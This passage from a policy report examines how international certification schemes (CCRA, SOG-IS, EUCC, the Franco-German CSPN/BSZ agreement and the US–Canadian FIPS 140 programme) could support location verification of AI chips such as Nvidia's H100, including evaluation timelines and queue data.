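None of this is legally enforceable, because under Article 18 the arrangement has no binding effect in national, international or European law, and members agree not to try to enforce it in court. Under the same article in the 2000 text, a certificate does not guarantee the product, and a state does not endorse the product by recognising another state's certificate. Other articles of that text let a member leave by written notice, or refuse particular certificates if negotiations over a disagreement fail. If American officials ignored the Dutch certificate, neither the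 chip maker nor the Dutch government could take them to court under the CCRA.

Such a loose commitment probably made it easier for governments to join. Governments also have a practical reason to honour it, because a state that rejects foreign certificates without good cause invites the same treatment for its own companies. That incentive is weaker for certificates used to enforce export controls, because a government that suspects a flaw in a location check risks much more by accepting the certificate than it would if it suspected a flaw in a printer.

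### Thirty-six members, without Taiwan

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 members. Eighteen of them issue certificates: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The other 18, including Israel, Indonesia, New Zealand, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, only accept them.

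The states that issue certificates cover much of the AI chip supply chain. They include the United States, which designs most of the chips, South Korea, which makes much of their memory, and Japan and the Netherlands, which supply essential manufacturing equipment. Malaysia, where the Dutch firm in the earlier example has its data centre, also issues certificates. Within the CCRA's limits, a Malaysian certificate has the same standing as an American one, even though Malaysia hosts the data centres that the location check would monitor. Dutch officials might reasonably trust the two to different degrees, but Article 2 gives them no way to recognise one government's certificates at a lower level than another's.

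The membership has grown from 13 countries in 2000, but the five that joined in 2024 and 2025 (Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus) all joined as states that accept certificates but don't issue them. Poland and Qatar became issuers in 2023. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre saw limited demand for certification from British buyers and developers, and concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security. New Zealand stopped issuing them in October 2021. If the United Kingdom adopted a location rule for chips, it would have to rely on foreign certificates or rebuild its testing capacity.

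Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not on the list, but chips made there can still be certified. The 2000 text requires the certification body to be in the issuing member's country but does not restrict where the factory is. The Californian company can therefore apply in the United States or the Netherlands and give the laboratory samples from its Taiwanese production line.

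Taiwan has no standing of its own in the CCRA, so its officials cannot issue certificates that members have undertaken to recognise or take part in assessing other certification bodies, and they have not promised to accept anyone else's certificates. If a certificate depended on security at the factory, foreign assessors would have to arrange access outside the CCRA, with the manufacturer or the Taiwanese authorities.

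Taiwan would have difficulty joining. Participants are government agencies that represent "their country or countries", none of the 36 members has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and any one of them could block its admission. A separate agreement among the states most involved in the chip supply chain might be easier to negotiate. China is not a member either, so its officials can affect members' decisions only by influencing other governments.

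### The smaller European circle

European governments had their own recognition agreement before the CCRA. SOG-IS, the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, approved the first version in November 1997. The January 2010 version, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), had eight participants: France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway. Only government bodies from the EU and the European Free Trade Association could take part. The agreement excludes purely commercial certification bodies on the grounds that it depends on "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations".

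Members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4 without requiring a collaborative profile. They could recognise higher levels in agreed "technical domains", which are product categories with their own evaluation methods. To issue certificates that other members would recognise at those levels, a certification body had to give additional proof of its competence in the domain.

The first domain was smart cards and similar devices. BSI records that only the German, French, British and Dutch certification bodies had the special status when the agreement came into force. A second domain, hardware devices with "security boxes", covers products such as cryptographic modules. SOG-IS also planned common documents on attack methods, which certification bodies with the special status would have to apply.

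A smart card and the security block of an AI chip both hold a secret key in silicon, and both may have to protect it from the person holding the device. So when European governments agreed to recognise foreign evaluations of smart cards, those evaluations addressed almost the same problem that location verification poses. The agreement involved a handful of qualified certifiers and a narrow range of products. It is good evidence that such recognition is politically possible among close partners, but weaker evidence that their laboratories were equally good, since governments can agree to accept results without ever comparing them on the same chip.

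### The EU scheme

The European Union has since turned this cooperation into law through a certification scheme called the EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. The opening of the regulation, reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, states that the scheme builds on the SOG-IS agreement and its procedures. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the scheme as voluntary for suppliers and lists chips among the products it covers.

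The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on the depth of the vulnerability analysis. The table compares them with the highest assurance that members recognise under the CCRA.

| Vulnerability analysis level | Assumed attacker | Lowest EAL that includes it | CCRA, no collaborative profile | CCRA, collaborative profile | EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | EAL1 | Recognised | Recognised | Substantial |
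| 2 | Basic | EAL2 | Recognised | Recognised | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 | Counts as level 2 | Recognised if the profile includes it | High |
| 4 | Moderate | EAL5 | Counts as level 2 | Beyond the ceiling | High, with restrictions |
| 5 | High | EAL6 | Counts as level 2 | Beyond the ceiling | High, with restrictions |

A Dutch law that required only a "high" EUCC certificate would accept chips tested at any vulnerability analysis level from 3 to 5. The EUCC label must also show the vulnerability analysis level, so lawmakers could require a specific level instead.

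The restrictions on levels 4 and 5 matter for AI chips. A product can be certified at these levels if it belongs to one of the two technical domains inherited from SOG-IS, or if it follows a protection profile on an approved list. In the January 2025 consolidated version of the regulation, that list contained only two profiles, both for equipment used in electronic signatures. For any other product, the certifier must show that the case is exceptional and propose an evaluation method, which the national authority must approve.

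A large AI processor does not look much like a smart card, but its security block might qualify as a similar device, since the regulation recommends profiles for several kinds of security chip, including the trusted platform modules found in PCs. The company could then use a composite evaluation, in which one laboratory evaluates the underlying component and shares its results with the laboratory evaluating the larger product. ENISA reports that a December 2025 amendment updated the documents on integrated circuits and on rating attacks against smart cards, so the methods for such components are still being maintained.

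#### Checks on the certifiers

The EUCC is stricter than the CCRA about who may evaluate and certify products. For certificates at the "high" level, a national authority must authorise both the certification body and the laboratory, after interviews and at least one pilot case. The laboratory must be able to judge whether a product resists skilled and well-resourced attackers.

Certification bodies that issue these certificates must also undergo peer assessment at least every five years. The interval is the same as under the CCRA, but here the body cannot refuse. An assessment team normally visits the body and, where a technical domain is involved, also visits the laboratories and questions evaluators about specific attack methods. The team's report goes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, a committee of national authorities. If the body fails to correct its shortcomings in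 time, the group may issue a negative opinion for ENISA to publish. Other governments can then learn that a certifier is weak before one of its certified products fails.

#### Certificates from outside the EU

Under Article 44 of the European Commission's regulation, a non-EU country that wants its own EUCC certifications recognised must conclude an agreement with the Union, so an American certificate does not become an EUCC certificate merely because the United States belongs to the CCRA. Good test reports alone would not qualify a country, because it also needs an independent public authority with powers of investigation and effective penalties, an independent accreditation body, and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and complaints. An agreement on the "high" level also requires a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment.

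The American vendor could apply directly to a European certification body instead, because the regulation does not limit applications to European companies. But it might have to start again, because the regulation provides for reusing results from earlier certifications under the EUCC, other EU schemes and the national schemes that the EUCC replaced, but not from American evaluations.

Whether the Dutch officials could accept an American certificate would therefore depend on how their parliament worded the location rule. The certificate would satisfy a rule that required a CCRA certificate at EAL2, but not one that required an EUCC certificate at vulnerability analysis level 5, however thorough the laboratory had been.

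It is less clear whether the CCRA covers EUCC certificates. The EUCC uses the versions of the Common Criteria that CCRA participants publish, so the tests are compatible. But in February 2025, national schemes in the EU lost their effect for products covered by the EUCC, though certifications already under way had another year to finish. Seven of the CCRA's 18 issuing states belong to the EU, so their new certificates for products such as chips now come under EU rules. Those rules allow accredited bodies outside government to issue some certificates, whereas the CCRA accepts only government certifiers.

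The EU regulation does not specify how the United States or Japan should treat an EUCC certificate. The United States would treat the Dutch EAL4 certificate in the earlier example as EAL2 only if it also met the CCRA's conditions. Allies planning a shared chip certificate would need to agree on how countries outside the EU would treat EUCC certificates before a vendor paid for an evaluation.

### A Franco-German agreement on short evaluations

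France and Germany have also agreed to recognise each other's fixed-time evaluations, called CSPN in France and BSZ in Germany, which are much quicker than conventional Common Criteria evaluations. In a fixed-time evaluation, the certifier approves a budget of working days and the laboratory does what it can within that budget. In a conventional Common Criteria evaluation, the assurance level determines what the laboratory must do, and the work has no fixed time limit.

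The cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI first agreed to recognise each other's certificates in ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022). They replaced it with ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2024). Both agreements set a default evaluation budget of 25 person-days, plus 10 if cryptography is essential to the product's security. A location check would need the extra 10, for a total of 35 days, or seven working weeks for one evaluator. The budget before the cryptographic supplement must be between 15 and 50 days, unless a special method justifies an exception.

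Under the 2022 agreement, the laboratory must use that time to check that the security functions exist and work as described, try to break them, review the user instructions, and analyse the cryptography. It must be free to run tests that could destroy the product. The 2022 version also specified an attacker equivalent to vulnerability analysis level 3. The 2024 version refers instead to a European standard, EN 17640, applied at the EU's "high" assurance level.

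This is appealing for location checks delivered as firmware, since legislators may want an answer within months. But the method suits small products. If a product is too large for the maximum budget, the parties must split it into separate evaluations or find another approach. In 35 days, a laboratory might be able to evaluate the firmware that responds to landmark servers, but hardly the physical defences of a whole AI processor.

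The vendor also may not change the product during the evaluation, even to fix a bug. If the laboratory found a flaw in the firmware, the repaired version would need its own evaluation. This is inconvenient for the vendor, but it lets a recognising state know exactly which version the laboratory examined.

Either agency can refuse to recognize a certificate if there is evidence that the process fell short, if recognition would conflict with the law, or if either country requires a special national method for that product. Each must publish a list of its special methods, so vendors can find out in advance where recognition might fail. France or Germany could add a national method for location checks and apply it to every vendor without accusing the other country's laboratory of poor work.

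Like the CCRA, the agreement is not legally binding. Either side can withdraw on four weeks' notice. The 2024 version was to run for two years, and the two sides intended to make it permanent if the cooperation went well.

The agreement between France and Germany offers a model for chip certification in which two governments with similar schemes start alone and leave wider membership for later. In 2022 they planned to consider admitting other countries after two years, and to look at setting up peer review. The 2024 version still had only two members. A pair or a small group may be a realistic start for states that want to recognise each other's location checks soon, but France and Germany had the advantage of working schemes on both sides before they signed.

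## What the US–Canadian FIPS 140 programme validates

The United States and Canada went further than France and Germany. Since 1995 they have jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which issues one certificate for both countries, so neither has to recognise the other's. It tests products against FIPS 140, a US federal standard for the parts of a computer that encrypt and sign data and store keys. Location verification depends on such a part. Nvidia's H100, one of the most smuggled AI chips, already has a certificate.

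FIPS 140 sets the same requirements for every vendor at a given level, and a laboratory checks them one by one. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, a vendor can write its own security target, and evaluators then look for ways to defeat the product. FIPS 140 certificates are therefore easier to compare, but the laboratory has no general duty to look for attacks that the standard does not mention.

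### The module and its boundary

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware inside a boundary that the vendor draws. The laboratory can largely ignore anything outside that boundary, as it can with anything outside the scope of a Common Criteria evaluation. If Nvidia drew the boundary around the security block alone, the tests would cover the circuit that signs a location reply but not the firmware elsewhere on the chip that decides when to send one.

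The current version, FIPS 140-3, mostly refers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, replaces some of the annexes with its own documents, including the list of approved algorithms. A foreign government that relies on FIPS certificates therefore accepts American choices about cryptography, even though the underlying standards are international. That matters to governments that remember the suspicions that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator NIST once approved, contained an NSA backdoor.

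The requirements fall into eleven areas, such as physical security, key management, self-tests and operator authentication. The laboratory rates the module from Level 1 to Level 4 in each area that applies, and the lowest rating becomes the overall level. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of modules that the laboratory atsec has helped to certify, includes several versions of Apple's Secure Key Store marked "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A government worried about tampering should check the physical security rating, because the overall level may be lower.

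The meaning of a security level also depends on the type of module. NIST's *Certificate #4955* records an overall Level 2 for a firmware module. The machine that runs the firmware has to provide its physical protection, so Level 2 on that certificate means something quite different from Level 2 on a chip.

### Testing the algorithms and the random numbers

To test an algorithm, a NIST server generates inputs, the module processes them, and the server checks the results. For encryption, the server can compare each output with the known correct answer. Signatures often use a random number, so they differ each time, but the server can verify them with the public key. It also sends the module some corrupted signatures, which the module must reject.

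These tests are good at finding accidental errors but much worse at finding sabotage, because they cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A chip built to leak its key when it receives one particular 256-bit number would almost certainly pass.

Random numbers need separate tests because a predictable one can expose the key. ECDSA, a common signature method, uses a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who sees two signatures made with the same number can calculate the private key. Sony reused the number when signing PlayStation 3 software, and in 2010 hackers calculated its signing key. If an AI chip reused a number in this way, a smuggler could copy its identity without opening the chip's package.

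The laboratory therefore measures how unpredictable the chip's noise source is. The measure is min-entropy, which depends on how often an attacker's best guess would be right. If the most likely output has probability *p*, each output provides

*h* = −log₂ *p*

bits of min-entropy. A perfect source of single bits has *p* = 0.5 and provides one full bit each time. A source that produces a 1 in 60% of cases provides only 0.74 bits, so the chip would need at least 348 of its outputs, rather than 256, to make a 256-bit secret.

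NIST's method calls for a million consecutive samples, plus a thousand samples after each of a thousand restarts. The restart samples help detect a source that looks random while running but starts with a similar sequence each time the chip powers up. That fault would be easy to miss on a test bench and quite serious for data-centre chips, which restart together after a power cut.

### Physical security at the four levels

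At Level 1, a module needs only production-grade components. Level 2 also requires tamper evidence, such as a seal or coating that shows damage if somebody opens the module, and a casing that hides what is inside. Ordinary opaque chip packaging can be enough.

Level 3 requires a casing or coating so hard that breaking through it would probably wreck the module. If the casing has removable covers, opening one must erase any unprotected keys. Attackers also use extreme temperatures and voltages to make chips malfunction, so the vendor must either build in sensors that respond to these conditions or have the laboratory confirm that the module stays secure outside its normal range.

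At Level 4, the module must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase its keys. It must also have built-in temperature and voltage protection and resist attempts to induce faults.

| Level | Minimum physical protection | Operator authentication | A validated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Not required | AMD's security coprocessor in its "Turin" server processors |
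| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering | By role | Nvidia's H100 |
| 3 | Hard casing; opening a cover erases keys | By individual | Thales TCT's Luna T-Series |
| 4 | Detects penetration from any side and erases keys | By individual, with more than one factor | IBM's 4769 and 4770 security cards |

The IBM cards and the Luna T-Series, whose validation Thales TCT (2026) announced in July 2026, are hardware security modules, which are built mainly to protect keys. AI chips are built for computing, and their dense power connections and heavy cooling make it difficult to seal the whole package in a protective envelope. A stronger security block inside the chip is a more realistic aim. AMD's coprocessor is a security block inside a chip, but its Level 1 rating shows that a certificate for such a block does not imply strong physical protection.

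### Vendor, laboratory and two governments

NIST's *Modules In Process* describes how a vendor gets a module certified. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and supplies the module and its documents. The laboratory runs the prescribed tests and sends the results to the CMVP with a signed letter recommending validation. Government reviewers briefly check the submission, then review it fully and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to test again. After a final review, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes the validation.

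The US and Canadian reviewers work from the laboratory's documents, so they depend on the laboratory much as Common Criteria certifiers do. Vendors often pay for help preparing for validation, and Nvidia used a consultancy, Corsec, for the H100. Some laboratories sell this help alongside the conformance tests. For FIPS 140-3, atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* page lists training, readiness assessments and support in producing the security policy.

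The security policy is a public document in which the vendor describes the module, its boundary and its rules of use. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), for example, runs to 73 pages. The security policy is the most useful part of the record for a foreign official, because it lists the module's keys and describes how the module creates and stores them and which services can use them.

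Both governments endorse the validations. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) covers 48 modules that the programme validated between August and November 2025. Officials signed it digitally for each government in December 2025 and January 2026, after the programme had listed the modules on its website. The certificate describes that website as the official list, so it is the place to check a module's status.

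The two agencies that issue the certificate give no warranty and have not tested the module's reliability. A vendor may label a product as compliant only while the product uses the validated version of the module. This is a problem for the firmware update that Avellar and Grunewald propose for location checks, because if the update changed anything inside the H100's boundary, the chip would no longer match its certificate until the programme had approved the change.

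### Reliance without a treaty

The United States and Canada run a single programme, so they avoid the difficulty of getting a Dutch EAL4 certificate recognised under the CCRA. A module validated at Level 3 has that status in both countries, and neither government has to judge whether the other's certifiers are more lenient. Vendors cannot seek out the more lenient government, though they can still look for a lenient laboratory.

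Canada helps to run the programme and co-signs the certificates, but FIPS 140 is an American standard, and the US Secretary of Commerce approves it. An ally that joined a similar programme for AI chips might therefore help decide which chips passed but have no say in the requirements. A parliament could find that hard to accept if its country's companies could buy only chips certified under the programme.

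Other governments and industries can rely on FIPS certificates without joining the programme. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates set common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, which requires the issuers to keep their signing keys in suitable hardware. It accepts FIPS 140 at Level 3 or a suitable Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 or higher. A Dutch issuer can therefore meet this worldwide rule with a FIPS certificate, although the Netherlands has no agreement with the CMVP. Treating the two certificates as interchangeable is convenient for buyers but would be risky for a location check, because FIPS Level 3 is a set of fixed requirements, while EAL4 includes a search for exploitable weaknesses.

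A government could quickly write the same kind of rule for chips, but it would have no right to observe the certifiers, take part in their reviews or object if they changed the requirements. CCRA members at least check each other through shadow certifications and periodic assessments. A state outside the CMVP can rely only on the published record and its general confidence in the US and Canadian governments.

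Foreign laboratories and vendors can take part. NIST's accreditation body, NVLAP, has accredited laboratories in Japan, Spain and Australia as well as in North America. A laboratory in Japan still sends its report to the CMVP, so the result is not a Japanese certificate. On 23 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) included modules from Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, KIOXIA and Toshiba of Japan, and Alibaba and Hikvision of China. The United States has restricted exports to Hikvision since 2019, so being on the list does not mean that the US government trusts a company. Chip certification could likewise separate the decision about whether the cryptography works from the decision about who may buy or sell the product.

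Japan and South Korea also run their own programmes. Japan's JCMVP uses ISO/IEC 19790, which makes it easier to reuse test results, but a common standard does not oblige either side to accept the other's certificates. The editions can also differ, since FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 text and ISO published a new one in 2025. South Korea's KCMVP was built around Korean ciphers such as ARIA and SEED, which are not on NIST's approved list. A FIPS certificate provides no evidence that a module implements those ciphers correctly, so it could not simply replace a Korean one. States that wanted to recognise each other's chip certificates would first have to agree on a list of algorithms.

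### Nvidia's H100

The public record of the H100's validation begins on 22 February 2024, the date given for the chip in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025). The snapshot is an academic project's archived copy of NIST's list of modules under test. A listing means that the vendor has a contract with a laboratory and that the laboratory has the module and its documents. According to NIST's *IUT List* (2026), the CMVP has no detailed information about a module until the laboratory submits its report.

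The chip was still on that list on 20 August 2025, eighteen months later. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows that it had reached the government review stage by 24 July 2026. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* then announced that Nvidia had completed validation at Level 2 under certificate 5446.

Corsec gives no date for the H100's validation, but the list on atsec's site dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August. The programme numbers certificates in order, so it almost certainly validated the H100 between those dates. The process took about 29 months from the first listing, and the laboratory stage took at least three-fifths of that time. Nvidia had been selling the chip since 2022, so a rule requiring validation before sale would have kept the H100 off the market for most of its commercial life, unless Nvidia had started the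 process much earlier.

For location checks, the certificate's scope matters more than its date. The module's name, "H100 Tensor Core GPU", suggests that the boundary encloses the whole GPU, but Corsec's announcement does not describe the boundary, list the tested functions or mention attestation keys. The announcement is therefore not evidence that the programme has validated the H100's attestation.

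The H100 certainly can perform attestation. Intel (2026) lists it among the GPUs that its remote attestation service supports. But a chip can have a validated encryption engine and an attestation function that the laboratory never examined. Before relying on certificate 5446 for a location check, Dutch officials would need to find three things in the security policy:

- The attestation key appears among the keys that the module protects.
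- Signing an attestation report is one of the approved services, and the signature algorithm has its own test record.
- The validated firmware version is the one that the Dutch firm's chips run.

The certificate is evidence that the key is safe only if the policy lists the key. If it does, the officials have good evidence that the chip generates, stores and uses the key as the standard requires, but they would still have to consider the rest of the attestation system. A certificate for the GPU's hardware and firmware would not cover software on the host computer, such as the outdated drivers to which NVIDIA traced the false alarms.

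The certificate also would not establish where a chip is. An H100 produces valid signatures and would pass every algorithm test whether it is in Shenzhen or Malaysia. FIPS 140 also has no requirement for how quickly a module signs, so a laboratory would have to measure the shortest signing time separately.

Nvidia is already putting newer hardware through the programme. The "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module", apparently a security controller in its Vera processor, entered the government queue on 21 August 2026 and was under review on 6 November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). NIST's list of 23 November did not name it, but that list included nine unnamed modules, so it may still have been under review. The name suggests a narrower boundary than the H100's. If Nvidia used the same controller in several products, one validation might provide evidence for all of them,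 which would help a company that releases new processors every year or two.

### When the owner is the attacker

Level 2 is a weak guarantee for a chip in a smuggler's hands. Tamper evidence is useful to a bank that inspects its equipment for signs of tampering. A smuggler has little reason to avoid breaking a seal, and an inspector will not see the broken seal if the chip is in Shenzhen. The H100's physical protection may be better than its overall level, as with Apple's modules, but the only physical protection that an overall Level 2 rating guarantees is tamper evidence.

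Operator authentication has a similar limitation. It stops people without the right credentials from administering the module, but in a data centre that has diverted its own chips, the administrator has those credentials.

Level 3 or 4 would help more, since a chip that erased its key when opened would leave a smuggler no key to extract and use to fake answers to location checks. But the chip could still train models after failing those checks, unless its designers had made the processor unable to run without the key. Somebody would therefore still have to act when a chip stopped answering.

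Tamper sensors also need power to respond to a drill, even during the weeks a chip may spend in a crate. Security cards can carry batteries for this purpose. Adding one to every AI chip would be a real cost, and a flat battery could make a chip lose its identity key even if nobody had tampered with it. Designers could instead store the key in a form that is hard to read even when the chip is off, but the laboratory would then have to judge how hard it is to read.

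The most worrying attacks may leave no damage. An attacker can sometimes work out a key by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it signs. This suits a smuggler because the chip still works afterwards, even if he ruins a few others while developing the method. ISO/IEC 19790 has a section on such non-invasive attacks, but NIST had not yet defined any approved tests for them when it published its supplement on the subject in 2020. A high physical rating under FIPS 140 would therefore not show whether a chip could resist the attack a smuggler would most want to use.

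A Common Criteria vulnerability analysis can cover this gap, because evaluators can try such attacks. Nvidia has had software for vehicles evaluated under Common Criteria. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) records a Dutch EAL4 certificate for this software, which the laboratory SGS Brightsight evaluated. The vulnerability analysis was at level 3, below the level 4 or 5 that an attestation key in a smuggled GPU would need.

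## Programme records: how long evaluation takes and how certificates age

The H100's 29 months in the FIPS 140 programme are a poor guide to how long the next AI chip will take, because the government's part of the process became much shorter in 2026. Laboratory work has not obviously sped up, and a certificate for location checks might first need requirements that nobody has written. After certification, an update can leave the chip running firmware that no laboratory has examined.

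### Writing the requirements

The Dedicated Security Components profile, the nearest thing the Common Criteria have to a profile for an AI chip's security block, took almost 45 months to write, according to announcements on the Common Criteria website. In December 2016, the group behind the profile published a draft description of the devices' capabilities and the threats against them. The public could not comment on actual requirements until the group released a draft profile in May 2019, nearly two-thirds of the way through. Another draft followed in March 2020, and version 1.0 in September 2020.

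Other groups were about as slow. The Swedish and German certification schemes published the essential requirements for databases in October 2016, and the finished profile came out in June 2020. Going from a full public draft to version 1.0 took under four months for databases, about a year for biometric systems, 13 months for printers and 16 months for the security components. A group writing a profile for location checks could save time by starting from an existing draft, but it would still have to agree on how strong an attacker the chip must withstand.

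Revisions are slow too. The security components group released drafts of version 2.0 for review in June and September 2024, and the last comment period closed that October. By the end of December 2025, the group had not announced a final version on the website. Chip makers were therefore still using a profile from 2020, although Nvidia had since moved from the A100 to the H100 and then to Blackwell.

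Replacing a standard takes longer than writing one. The US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, and the programme began accepting modules for it in September 2020. The last certificates under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, remained active until September 2026, seven and a half years after the approval, even though most of the new requirements came from an ISO text published in 2012. Governments that tighten a location standard should expect chips certified under the old and new versions to be on sale together for years.

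### Laboratory work

Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* that the testing itself takes two to four months for a typical Level 1 module. Hardware at Level 2 or above also needs physical tests, so the vendor has to ship samples or bring the testers to the product.

Modules often spend much longer than that at the laboratory stage. The H100 was there for at least 18 months, and NIST's list of 28 November 2026 included an AWS Nitro module that had been under test since September 2025. The listed time includes any weeks the vendor spends fixing faults or rewriting documents, so it measures the vendor's total wait rather than the laboratory's workload.

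A vendor also needs separate certificates for the algorithms and the source of random numbers before the laboratory can submit its report. Geomys, which maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic module, reported in November 2025 that its laboratory had asked for another 300 million samples from the random source. By February 2026, it had finished all its algorithm and functional tests but could not submit the module because the certificate for the random source had not arrived.

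NIST has tried to limit how long modules stay in evaluation. Its *2016-2014 Notices* announced that from July 2017 the programme would drop modules from the laboratory list after 18 months. From 2018 it would also drop modules it had not validated within two years of submission, and vendors would have to resubmit them and pay a new fee.

Laboratory capacity could become a problem if several governments required certified chips at once. Lawlor counted 23 accredited laboratories worldwide, and few are likely to have experience with large AI processors. In March 2026, NIST announced in *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* that it was pausing applications from new laboratories. An ally that wanted to set up its own laboratory for FIPS testing of chips could not have applied while the pause lasted.

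### The government queue

Vendors used to wait much longer for government reviewers than for laboratories. In September 2020, atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* put the queue at about nine months. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reported a wait of 647 days for FIPS 140-3 modules in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. An estimate of two years was about right in mid-2024 but is now badly out of date.

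In January 2026, David Hawes, who manages the programme at NIST, told an advisory board that the last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average and that the backlog had fallen to about six months, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). CyberScoop dates the two-year peak to 2020, which conflicts with atsec's figure from that year, and Corsec's figures suggest that the peak came later. The 348-day average covers modules that joined the queue when it was longer, so it overstates the wait for a new one.

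The number of modules in the government stages rose before it fell:

| Date | Modules in process |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 |
| 11 July 2026 | 270 |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 |

The first figure comes from Lawlor, the three summer figures from sec-certs, and the last from NIST (2026). Vendors hurrying to replace FIPS 140-2 certificates before September may have caused some of the summer peak. If so, part of the later fall reflects fewer submissions rather than faster reviews.

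The stages at which modules are waiting have changed more than the total number waiting. On 11 July, more than 50 were waiting for a reviewer to start. By 30 November, only 13 of the 172 listed modules were. Nine of those had been at that stage for 5 to 33 days. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, one since August of that year, and no reason is listed.

Most of the rest were further along. Reviewers were examining 69 modules, 20 of which had been at that stage for at least two months. Another 71 were at the comment stage: in 52 cases the laboratory had to answer the government's comments, and in 19 the government had to respond to the laboratory's answers. A new module is now unlikely to wait long for a reviewer, but it may spend months under review.

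#### What NIST changed

Government reviewers used to read hundreds of pages for each module, many of them in unsearchable PDFs. Hawes said this work typically went to junior staff. NIST has since introduced a standard format that software can process. It also now runs a quick check for problems before a submission joins the queue, so the laboratory can fix them during time it would otherwise spend waiting.

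According to Lawlor, the programme also told laboratories in October 2025 that it would examine certain modules, such as Level 1 software, less broadly, through "focused reviews". It aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026. Hawes's figures suggest that it met the first target. It missed the second but had come close by November 2026.

It did this with fewer people. The NIST laboratory that houses the programme lost about 89 employees in a year and had 289 left. Lawlor estimated that only about 15 people worked on the programme itself, in both countries. Hawes said the queue would have been much shorter without the recent departures.

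More automation may follow. NIST (2025) conceded that the time needed for testing and validation is "often incompatible with industry requirements". *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes a system in which laboratories would submit structured test evidence for software to check. The system was still a pilot in October 2025, and NIST published the draft report on it in April 2026, so it probably accounts for little of the improvement so far. Hawes eventually wants to validate modules in "days".

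AI chips may gain less from these changes than software does. Reviewers who spend less time on Level 1 software have more time for everything else, but someone must still judge the evidence from a Level 2 chip's physical tests. Where the government reviews less, a state that relies on the certificate depends more on the laboratory.

#### Estimating the wait for a new module

In a steady queue, the average time a module spends in the process equals the number of modules there divided by the number that leave each month:

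*W* = *L* / *λ*

atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) reported that the programme planned to start with 24 reviews a month from January 2025. With 236 modules in process, that rate implies a wait of about 300 days, not far from the 348 days NIST measured.

At the same rate, the 181 modules in process on 30 November would take seven and a half months. The programme has at times worked much faster. It issued 16 certificates in the eight days between 28 July and 5 August 2026, and at two a day it would clear 181 modules in three months. Eight days is weak evidence for a lasting rate, so three to eight months seems a reasonable planning range for a chip that enters the government stages now.

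### Individual modules in the queue

Records for individual modules show the same change. In this table, the wait runs from a module's first appearance in the government stages to the start of its review.

| Module | First listed | Wait for a reviewer | Review and comments | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro card | 24 May 2025 | 329 days | 48 days | Final checks, 5 June 2026 |
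| Intel FNIC control plane | 7 June 2025 | 250 days | 91 days | Final checks, 14 May 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera controller | 21 August 2026 | 26 days | At least 51 days | Under review, 6 November 2026 |

The durations could be slightly off because they come from sec-certs, whose archive misses some days. The AWS card spent 301 days under the label "Review Pending" and another 28 under "Pending Review". The second label replaced the first in the archive in March 2026, so it makes sense to count both as one wait.

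The Vera controller's wait was less than a tenth as long as the AWS card's, but by 6 November its review had already lasted longer than the AWS card's review and comments combined. NIST's list of 30 November still does not include the controller, and it cannot be considered certified until a certificate number appears.

The H100 was still waiting for a reviewer on 11 July 2026 and almost certainly had its certificate by 5 August, so the last stages, the review and any comments, took less than four weeks.

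SafeLogic's software module is a useful comparison because the company predicted when it would be validated. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that the module had entered the queue on 19 May 2026 and that SafeLogic expected validation before the end of the year. Even in the improved queue, the module had been in process for 195 days by 30 November, when the government was considering the laboratory's answers to its comments. SafeLogic may well be right about the date.

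### The interim validations of 2024

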